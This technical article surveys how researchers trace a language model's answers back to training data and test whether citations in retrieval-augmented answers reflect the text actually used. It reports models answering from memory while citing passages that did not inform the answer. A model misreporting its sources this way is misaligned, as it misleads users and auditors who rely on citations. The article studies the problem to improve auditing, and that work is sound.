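$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} \, P \, \frac{\nabla \text{Loss}(z)}{\sqrt{V}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(m,q) = \frac{G(m) \cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(m) \rVert \, \lVert G(q) \rVert}$$

- $\nabla \text{Loss}(z)$ is the gradient for the text $z$. For a question, only the tokens of the answer count.
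- $V$ holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient. Dividing by its square root stops a few weights with habitually large gradients from dominating the score.
- $P$ is a random projection, which compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 random mixtures of them. Dot products stay roughly the same, and the compressed gradients are small enough to store.
- $R$ records which directions many gradients have in common, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks those directions. Chang and colleagues include gradients from their test questions in $R$, so that a passage doesn't score highly just for containing a stock phrase like "was born in the city of".
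- Dividing by the lengths $\lVert G \rVert$ leaves only the directions of the two gradients, and puts the score between −1 and 1.

This example uses invented numbers and a model with only two weights, and it leaves out $P$ and $R$. The question is where the painter Jacques-Louis David was born, and the answer is "Paris". Gradients for the first weight are typically four times as large as those for the second, so $\sqrt{V} = (4, 1)$.

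| Text | Gradient | Gradient divided by $\sqrt{V}$ | Dot product with the answer, before dividing | Dot product, after dividing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer "Paris" | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | | | |
| Short biography of David | (8, 4) | (2, 4) | 44 | 14 | 0.99 |
| Long, unrelated page | (40, 2) | (10, 2) | 166 | 16 | 0.50 |

The unrelated page has a much higher raw dot product than the biography because its gradient for the first weight is very large. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ removes most of this difference, but the biography scores higher only if the score is also made independent of the gradients' sizes.

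In the real corpus, the passage that TrackStar ranked as most influential for this question was a biography that introduces David as "a French painter born in Paris on August 30, 1748". That passage also supports the answer, but for many other answers the top-ranked passage does not.

### The measured gap between support and influence

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using their eight-billion-parameter model and the 160 billion tokens it was trained on. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, which finds passages that are similar in meaning. They measured support by counting how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. They measured influence by applying the test of one extra training step to each of the top ten passages separately and averaging the results.

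| Texts searched | Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the correct answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| | Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Whole training corpus | BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| | Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Ordinary text search (BM25) was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding passages that change the prediction. For the whole corpus, another model judged whether passages stated the fact. A manual check found that it was wrong 11% to 13% of the time, too rarely to explain BM25's lead. However, the questions suit BM25 because they usually share distinctive names with the passages that answer them.

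The influence result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because TrackStar selects passages using gradients from the finished model, and the test's extra training step applies the same kind of gradient to that model. The test therefore confirms TrackStar's approximations work at this scale, but is weaker evidence that the passages mattered when the model first learned the fact.

Making a tracing method work at scale is difficult. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, did reasonably well when it had to pick the right sentences from a set with 300 distractors, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.401 (1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first). When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

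### When the top passage only reinforces an expectation

Like the professor's profile that ranked first for Alemayehu Shumye, many of TrackStar's top passages don't contain the fact. They include these:

- For the answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage is about a place called Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- For the answer that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, it is a genealogical note about a Lars Johan Larsson born in 1849.
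- For the answer that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, it is an article about a different Jean-Baptiste, who turned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into animated GIFs.

The first passage reinforces the expectation that places are named after people with similar names. The other two probably reinforce associations between first names and countries. The probability of "Paris" depends on how common it is as an answer, what usually follows "born in the city of", whether the name sounds French, and anything the model has learned about Forest himself. A passage that affects any of these can get a high score. About 62% of the top-ten passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some results are noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

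The results for wrong answers matter most to someone like Schrems. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions the model got wrong and looked for passages that influenced its answers. For 28.5% of the questions, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, but many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". A much larger share of the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

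For Schrems's wrong birthday, TrackStar might therefore return news stories about him and birth dates of other Austrians. OpenAI could truthfully describe these as the passages with the highest estimated influence, but none would contain the wrong date, so the list probably would not satisfy a request for the source of the data. If a page with the wrong date exists, BM25 would probably find it with far less computation. It makes sense to search for a supporting passage first and estimate influence only if that search fails.

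The gap may be narrower for larger models. Chang and colleagues tested models from 154 million to eight billion parameters, and TrackStar found more passages that state the fact for larger models and later in training. They conclude that more capable models rely more on such passages. They did not test models above eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this trend continues.

### Removing the relevant sentences and retraining

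Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on facts whose cause they could partly control. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common entities, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but the first model had learned 261 facts that the second had not. If the methods work, they should rank the removed sentences highly for these facts.

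With K-FAC, a closer approximation of the Hessian than TrackStar's, 19% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. At most 26% of the sentences retrieved by TrackStar, the best method for facts, mentioned both. The sentences that mention only one entity may still have real influence, because they are far more common and the second model had lost many of them too.

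However, some of the results are clearly artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing by the length of the gradient, which keeps long, unrelated pages from dominating the ranking but also gives a date line as much weight as a full article.

### Working backwards from the answer

Berdoz and colleagues reverse the calculation. They ask how training on the answer would change the model's error on each training passage. Starting from the finished model, they make one copy more likely to produce the answer and another copy less likely to, with ten training steps each. They then run every training passage $x$ through both copies and compute

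$$\text{score}(x) = \left| \, \text{Loss}(x, \theta_{-}) - \text{Loss}(x, \theta_{+}) \, \right|$$

where $\theta_{-}$ and $\theta_{+}$ are the weights of the two copies. The reversal makes sense because a dot product is the same in either direction. If training on a passage would make the answer more likely, a small training step on the answer should also make the passage more likely. The method needs no gradients for individual training passages when it scores them, only their errors.

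The experiments used small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or books. Berdoz and colleagues trained the Wikipedia model for one step on the top ten passages together and measured how much the probability of its output changed in either direction. The change was 78% for passages from the backward method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for both TrackStar and random passages. With only the top passage, BM25 did better than the backward method.

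TrackStar's score is surprisingly low given Chang and colleagues' results, which may be partly because the test favours the backward method. The test gives credit for passages that have a large effect in either direction, and the backward method ranks passages by almost the same quantity, whereas TrackStar ignores the size of the gradient by design. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of $R$ that comes from the test questions.

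Retraining provides better evidence. Removing the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and training again from scratch raised the error on the output more when the passages came from the backward method than when they came from BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. But the test covered only four generated sentences, and the model was trained on a tiny set of books.

The backward method must run the whole corpus through the model twice for every answer, and its developers call this impractical for industrial models. TrackStar also processes the whole corpus, but it stores the gradients and can reuse them for any number of questions.

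### How well influence scores predict retraining

In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for tracing training data, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four tracing methods against actual retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different parts of a dataset. For each run, they added up the scores each method gave to the passages used in training and checked whether the totals predicted the model's errors on 50 test passages.

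| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Rank correlation with retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrackStar | Final model | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.26 |
| SOURCE | Copies saved during training | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | A training run that it can replay step by step | 0.98 |

MAGIC is almost perfect because it calculates each passage's effect on the result through every later step of training. But an auditor who receives a finished model can't apply it to the original training, and most developers won't have trained their models in a way that permits it. The methods that work on finished models had only weak correlations. These results come from fine-tuning a small, old model, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to large ones.

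Repetition is one reason that gradient methods miss relevant documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew every document from which the model could have learned each fact. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 still performed well, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

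Yu and colleagues found two causes. A document usually states a fact in a few tokens, but its score averages over all of them, so irrelevant tokens drown out the relevant ones. The usual training error also has a small gradient wherever the model is already confident. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla \text{Loss} = (1-p)\, \nabla \left( -\log \frac{p}{1-p} \right)$$

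The expression in brackets on the right is the negative log-odds, an alternative measure of error that does not have this problem. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $(1-p)$ makes the gradient one hundredth of the alternative's. A document that states a fact the model has learned thoroughly can therefore get very little credit for that fact.

Using the log-odds and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and by up to 72 for other methods. Yu and colleagues also tested both changes on real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. The changes increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, so the documents it selected mattered more.

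Part of the gap that Chang and colleagues measured may therefore come from the method rather than from how models learn. They tried log-odds in TrackStar and saw little difference, but they multiplied the shrinking factor back in. Repeating their experiment without that factor would show how much of the gap remains.

### Choosing a method, and deleting what it finds

The choice of method can largely determine which documents look responsible. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that rankings based on text overlap had little in common with those based on gradients. They warn that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a case like Starbuck's, the two sides should therefore agree on a method before either sees any results.

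Deleting documents just because they have high scores is also risky. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a document, giving it less weight and changing the whole mixture of data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify another. They describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes.

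### What tracing costs at scale

TrackStar's index takes up 87 terabytes, about what one would expect for 365 million passages with 65,536 numbers each. With the same settings, an index for OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take up at least 750 terabytes. OLMoTrace's index for that corpus fits on 40 terabytes of disks.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces storage by approximating each table of gradient numbers with a few columns and rows. For a 64 by 64 table, it can store one column and one row, or 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This also saves time, since an earlier method spent 96% of each search reading gradients from disk. In one test with 1,000 questions and 233,000 training examples, search time fell from 211 seconds to 7.

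Li and colleagues applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters, but traced its answers only within a set of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about 1% of the number of passages in Chang and colleagues' corpus. Models learn most facts about people during initial training, so a search limited to fine-tuning data would probably miss whatever led to the Holmen story.

More accurate approximations take longer. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports that on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the full version of EK-FAC reached a fidelity of 0.40 and TrackStar reached 0.37, but EK-FAC took about nine times as long. Two other programs exceeded the limits of a machine with one high-end GPU and a terabyte of disk space.

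Shortlisting documents with BM25 and calculating influence only for those would save money, but the shortlist would leave out many of the passages that only an influence method can find, like the one about Gerlaw City. For this reason, Schoenegger and Roth advise against filtering documents with one type of method before applying another. The shortcut is more reasonable if OpenAI only wants to know whether a document accusing Holmen of murder influenced the story. It could search for such documents, remove any it finds and retrain a smaller model several times with and without them. If the search finds none, an influence ranking could at best suggest which other passages made the story more likely.

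## A test with invented articles whose source is known

Researchers can't easily tell whether a tracing method has found the right document for a fact like Mandelbrot's birthplace, because thousands of pages state it and nobody knows which of them the model learned it from. They can avoid this problem by inventing an entity, writing every document about it and training a model on those documents. If the model then answers questions about the entity better than chance, it must have learned something from those documents.

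Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) built FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia-style articles. The task is to find a document that supports a model's answer.

### From an invented lighthouse to a ranked list

Three language models wrote the articles, which are up to 500 words long and cover fictional people, places, events and technical concepts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any title that a language model classified as real.

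Suppose one article describes the Tarn Ovel lighthouse, which burned whale oil. (This example is made up and is not from FakeWiki.) A language model writes five short questions about each article, such as "What fuel did the Tarn Ovel lighthouse burn?" It also writes three kinds of variant:

- A paraphrase gives the same facts in different words.
- A "retro-generated" document hides the answers in an article about an unrelated invented topic. An article on a school of architecture might include a caption about a lamp fed with rendered blubber.
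- An anti-document is the original article with just enough changed or deleted that a reader can't answer any of the five questions. It still describes the lighthouse but no longer names the fuel.

The researchers took nine open-weight chat models, with about one to eight billion parameters, and trained each for three passes over the articles and their variants. They held back the questions until training was over. Each tracing method then received a model's response, in some cases with the question, and ranked the candidate documents. For the lighthouse, the ranking might begin like this:

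1. The anti-document
2. The original article
3. An article about a different invented lighthouse

The main score, Recall@10, is the share of responses for which the top ten documents include the original, a paraphrase or a retro-generated document. This ranking would count as a success on Recall@10 but fail on Recall@1, which considers only the top document.

The researchers also asked every question in four altered forms, inspired by prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. "RolePlay" presents the question as coming from someone such as a historian, and "NoiseInjection" puts unrelated sentences before it. "Obfuscate" replaces at least half of the key words with unrelated ones and records the substitutions, so a question might become "What teapot did the Tarn Ovel violin whisper?" "Indirect" turns the question into something like a riddle or an allegory.

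### How the methods rank documents

Li and colleagues tested eleven versions of text search. Most use an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Some versions compare the documents with the answer alone, and others with the question and answer together. Including the question makes a big difference because it contains the lighthouse's name, while the answer "whale oil" could fit many documents.

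ScoringModel is a small neural network trained to match responses with their sources. Its input can be text embeddings, the language model's internal activity, or both, and the researchers chose the best option for each model. It converts the response and each document into vectors and computes a score $s$, which is the cosine similarity of the two vectors divided by 0.05. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)} + \sum_{D^-} e^{s(r,D^-)}}$$

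where $r$ is the response, $D^+$ is a valid source and each $D^-$ is a wrong document, such as an anti-document. If the valid source has a similarity of 0.8 and the only wrong document has 0.7, the scores are 16 and 14 and the fraction is 0.88. Training pushes the fraction towards 1. The researchers trained ScoringModel on responses about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

SteerFuse needs no such training. It estimates whether pushing the model's internal state towards a document would make the answer more likely. For each document $D$, it averages the model's final-layer vectors while the model reads the document, which gives a direction $v_D$. One could mix a little of this direction into the state $h_i$ from which the model predicts each answer token:

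$$h_i' = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\, v_D$$

For small $\alpha$, the log-probability of the answer changes by about $\alpha \sum_i g_i \cdot (v_D - h_i)$, where $g_i$ is the direction that raises the probability of answer token $y_i$ fastest. Only the part with $v_D$ differs between documents, so the ranking depends on $\sum_i g_i \cdot v_D$. In the final layer,

$$g_i = W_{y_i} - \sum_w p(w)\, W_w$$

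where $W_w$ is the model's fixed output vector for vocabulary entry $w$, and $p(w)$ is the probability of that entry. SteerFuse drops the sum to save computation. It ranks documents by the cosine similarity between $v_D$ and the total of the answer tokens' output vectors, then combines this with an embedding search that uses the question and answer.

Dropping the sum matters because the remaining vectors $W_{y_i}$ are the same whenever the answer is "whale oil", whatever state the model was in when it produced those words. SteerFuse's internal evidence therefore comes from how the model reads the documents and includes no measurement of how it arrived at the answer.

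### The scores

These are the average Recall@10 scores across the nine models, in percent. The text search column uses the best-scoring of the eleven versions for each model and form of question.

| Form of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| RolePlay | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| NoiseInjection | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
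| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form. However, the eleven text methods it was compared with were fairly weak. They do not include BM25, which did well in tests by Chang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, and the only ones that match exact wording found the source less than 1% of the time. An abstract of the paper on Microsoft's website lists only seven text methods and puts the best average at 35.0, so the margin depends partly on which methods the researchers include.

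The text search scores also vary strangely between models. Given the same clean questions and the models' answers, one embedding search scored 61% to 77% on five of the models but only 29% to 41% on the other four. SteerFuse, which uses the same embedding model, scored almost the same as that search on the five models and 29 to 37 points higher on the four. Yet Li and colleagues attribute nearly all the benefit of combining SteerFuse's two parts to text search.

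These results would make sense if the standalone text search ran under less favourable settings on those four models. In that case, ScoringModel's real advantage on clean questions is probably closer to the 8 points it had on the other five models than to the overall 21. This would also weaken the paper's suggestion that larger models' internal states hold more recoverable information about sources. Those four models gained the most on altered questions, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as large as two of them, gained much less.

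The anti-documents are a good idea, but Recall@10 barely tests whether a method can reject them. A method that always ranked the anti-document first and the original second would score 100%. How often a method ranks a valid source first is a better guide to whether it can distinguish a document that contains the answer from one that only shares its topic. ScoringModel did this for 40% to 60% of clean questions, depending on the model.

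### What internal evidence added

Internal evidence added little to SteerFuse, which combines it with text search. The combination beat the better of the two alone by only 2.0 points on average, and about 96% of the improvement came from text search. When the researchers tuned the balance between the two, text search usually got at least three quarters of the weight. The exception was Obfuscate, where internal evidence added about 7.5 points, but SteerFuse still did worse there than the best text search.

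ScoringModel benefited more. On obfuscated questions, the version using only the language model's internal activity found the source more than three times as often as the version using only text embeddings. Presumably, the internal activity reflected the meaning of at least some of the scrambled questions rather than their misleading words.

This makes internal activity useful for search, but it may show only that language models are good at understanding text. The activity of a copy never trained on FakeWiki might match the response to the documents just as well, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Yu and colleagues tested a simpler comparison of final-layer activity on their invented facts, and it was poor at finding the training documents in every setting.

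### Whether the model used the document

Finding the lighthouse article does not show that the model used it, because a text search would rank the documents in the same order if a person, rather than the model, had typed "whale oil". Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation", and present their methods as aids for human reviewers rather than a way to assign legal responsibility.

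The results do not show that the models learned the facts. The paper does not report how often the models answered correctly, and a ranker can identify the source even when the answer is wrong. On clean questions, ScoringModel scored between 76.5% and 78.2% for every model, from the smallest to the largest, while an embedding search using only the answers ranged from 3% to 58%. If the answers differ that much in how well they identify the source, ScoringModel's nearly constant score suggests that it relies mostly on the question, which names the entity.

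Even a correct answer about an invented entity could be a guess. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on articles about invented events and tested them with multiple-choice questions, after removing any that a strong language model could answer without the article. Accuracy rose nearly as much for events left out of training as for events in the training articles. The models may have learned what answers in this kind of fiction tend to look like, or the supposedly separate events may have overlapped.

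Other benchmarks give stronger evidence that a model's answers came from its training text. Yu and colleagues checked that their models had learned the invented facts. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) swapped real entities in the training text and counted only answers that contained the altered fact. A model that repeats such an error almost certainly got it from the altered text.

FakeWiki also counts some documents in a way that matches neither support nor influence. The caption about rendered blubber counts as a valid source, although it doesn't support the claim that a particular lighthouse burned whale oil. The anti-document always counts as wrong, but the models apparently trained on the anti-documents too, and one could have influenced an answer by strengthening the model's representation of the lighthouse.

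Li and colleagues could test whether the lighthouse article and its variants caused the answer by training each model several times with and without them. This would not show which of those documents mattered.

### From invented entities to public figures

For a public figure like Schrems, a ranker could easily put one of the many supporting documents in its top ten. Its Recall@10 would be high, but the list would be little evidence of where the model learned the fact. Influence scores can also be unreliable here. Besides the effect of repetition, Yu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced the recall of TRAK, one of the gradient methods, to almost zero. A commercial model's training data contains plenty of such text, since many pages give someone's date of birth in nearly the same words.

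FakeWiki seems closer to the case of a private person with only a few pages about them. But every FakeWiki question has a valid source among the candidates, while there may be no document that accuses Holmen of murder. Even then, a ranker would return ten documents. Li and colleagues say their scores don't capture calibrated confidence, which for Holmen would matter more than the order of the list. They also note that their methods identify whole documents rather than the sentence that supports an answer.

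Another practical drawback of ScoringModel is that it needs examples of responses whose sources are already known. A developer could create them by adding invented articles to its own training data, but an outside auditor couldn't do this to a closed commercial model.

Adding invented entities after a model's main training may also change how it represents other entities. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained chat models on artificial documents and then asked them whether unrelated entities were real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became less able to tell what was real. This decline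 was much smaller when they trained one model on thousands of facts and stated the relevant fact before each document.

FakeWiki's models also started as chat models and trained on invented text, so they may have the same problem. If so, the familiarity signals that Ferrando and Brzezinka studied could be misleading in these models. Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the base model, which has had no chat training, and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model. This would probably be a better way to build the next FakeWiki.

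With invented entities, researchers can more reliably answer the simpler question of whether a developer used a particular collection of text at all. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, propose planting made-up facts in copyrighted text so that its owner can later check whether a model was trained on it. A newspaper could do this with an imaginary person, without needing to know which article influenced which answer.

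Outside the laboratory, it can be unclear whether a chatbot learned about an invented entity in training or by searching the web, even when the original sources are known. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two research reports about it in early 2024, and by that April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real. The information must have come from the team's documents, directly or through pages that repeated them. But April was probably too soon for most models to have trained on any of these, so at least some of the chatbots may have found them by searching the web.

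## Testing whether a cited answer came from the retrieved text

Many products that search the web add citations to their answers. A model can produce an answer about something like bixonimania from parametric memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree with it, so a citation doesn't establish where the information came from.

Researchers can often tell whether a cited answer came from the retrieved text by changing the text and asking again. If the answer changes too, the model can't be relying on memory alone.

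### Replacing a fact in every passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a version of this test called entity substitution. One of their questions was who the US fought in World War I, and the passage stated that the US declared war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". Among questions that a model had answered correctly before the change, they counted how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often the substitute ($p_s$), and calculated a memorization ratio:

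$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. On the questions used for fine-tuning, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). It was much lower on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Adding edited passages to the fine-tuning data cut one model's ratio from 30% to 3% on its training questions, so developers can train a model to rely more on the text it receives.

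When a model receives several passages, researchers need to edit all of them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models favoured the original answer if some passages still contained it. Even with every passage edited, 2% to 15% of answers came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the test to answers with citations. One of their questions was when Apple made the first iPhone. They replaced the correct year, 2007, with 1967 in every retrieved passage and asked the model again. There are several possible outcomes:

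| Date in the new answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 1967 | The date came from the passages |
| 2007 | The date came from memory |
| Neither, such as "the late 2000s" | Undecided |
| Both 1967 and 2007 | Undecided, unless the answer gives 1967 with a warning that it looks wrong, which counts as coming from the passages |

If the question itself had contained "2007", they would have discarded it, because the model could have copied the date from there.

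Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967", which is absurd but shows that the date came from the passages. For a question about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the researchers changed the film's date in the passages from 1977 to 1952. The model still gave 1977 and cited three passages that no longer contained that date. This shows that the date came from memory. It doesn't show where the model got the actor's name, Jerry Reed, because the researchers had not changed it.

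### How often the answers came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 800 factual questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain a changed answer. About 70% of the answers contained a number that also appeared in the passages. The test gave a result for 417 to 498 answers per model.

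| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages (93% to 98%), so a citation is almost no evidence that the model used the text. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, although the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama relied on memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

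The rates also depend on details of the test. The first version changed the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029, a model could copy 2016 from the title, and the test would wrongly count the answer as memory. The researchers found the error when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. After they edited the titles too and removed questions that contained the value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. An auditor who edits real web pages would have more places to check, such as captions and web addresses.

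Adding worked examples of a cited answer to the prompt also changed the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four.

### Whether the false date changes the behaviour

A model might normally use a passage but ignore it once it contains something implausible. The test would then count the answer as coming from memory, although the original answer had come from the passage. To see how much this matters, Abbas and colleagues varied how far they moved the dates:

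| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

So the objection is at least partly right. The smallest change probably gives the best estimates, because a model is less likely to reject a passage when a date is only three years off.

The 14B model also often flagged the edits. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates "seem unusually high" and could be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave both the planted and original values and questioned the source. The 7B model did this once. The 14B model did it 43 times even when the changes were two to five years, so it was not only reacting to impossible dates.

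The figure is 13.3% if these answers are counted as coming from the passages, 20% if they are left out, and 47% if they are counted as memory. None of these choices is clearly right, because the answers draw on both sources. Three people who judged a sample of the 14B model's answers tended to count such cases as memory.

Commercial models are probably much larger than 14 billion parameters, so they may flag planted errors more often. A product that can search again might also fetch an unedited page. The auditor would have to set the search results in advance and keep the planted changes small.

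The test can also miss reliance on memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce the original value for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of those it switched to the false value when the passages contained it. In the original run, memory and the passages agreed, so either could have produced the answer, and many ordinary answers may likewise have no single source. The test measures only how often memory overrides contradictory text, which probably happens more for facts that are common in the training data.

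If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an auditor should have it write that reasoning again after each edit to the retrieved text, because the old reasoning can lead it to the original answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes giving models edited passages together with reasoning that still led to the original answer. Two of the models followed the edited passages 45 to 59 percentage points more often when they answered in a separate request than when they continued from the old reasoning. The researchers also had a second model check that each edited text led to the new answer, a sensible precaution against clumsy edits.

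### Citations chosen after the answer

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to cite. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced the statement.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words of its answer into a passage that gave no evidence for it, then asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, and 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited.

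Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words to check whether the model would cite the passage anyway. If the model was already citing a passage for another sentence, it cited it again 79% to 90% of the time with the copied words and every time without them, so the words don't explain those citations. If the model had not cited a passage, it never cited it in the control, so the copied words did cause the new citations. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web text.

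In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead, even though the article was still in its input.

This shows that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. Value substitution gives better evidence of whether the model needed the passages.

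They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers. None was detectably better at citing, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because citing the wrong passage did not reduce the reward.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question about Uganda's capital. They then used activation patching to swap internal states with a run in which the document was irrelevant. A match between the two mentions of "Uganda" had a large effect on whether the model added a citation, while the state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most important. The model seems to decide whether to cite partly by matching entity names, in parallel with producing the answer.

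The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a document is about Uganda but doesn't name its capital. If a matching name is often enough for a model to cite a page, it could also cite one about a different person called Arve Holmen.

### Why checking for support does not help

Developers commonly check citations with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether a claim follows from a passage. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low scores from this model could identify claims that a language model made from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random claim from memory gets a more suspicious score than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The NLI model scored 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, and three other NLI models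 did no better.

Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument in ordinary use. If a model learned in training that the iPhone came out in 2007 and cites a passage with the same date, the passage supports the claim whether or not the model used it, so even a flawless support check would find nothing wrong.

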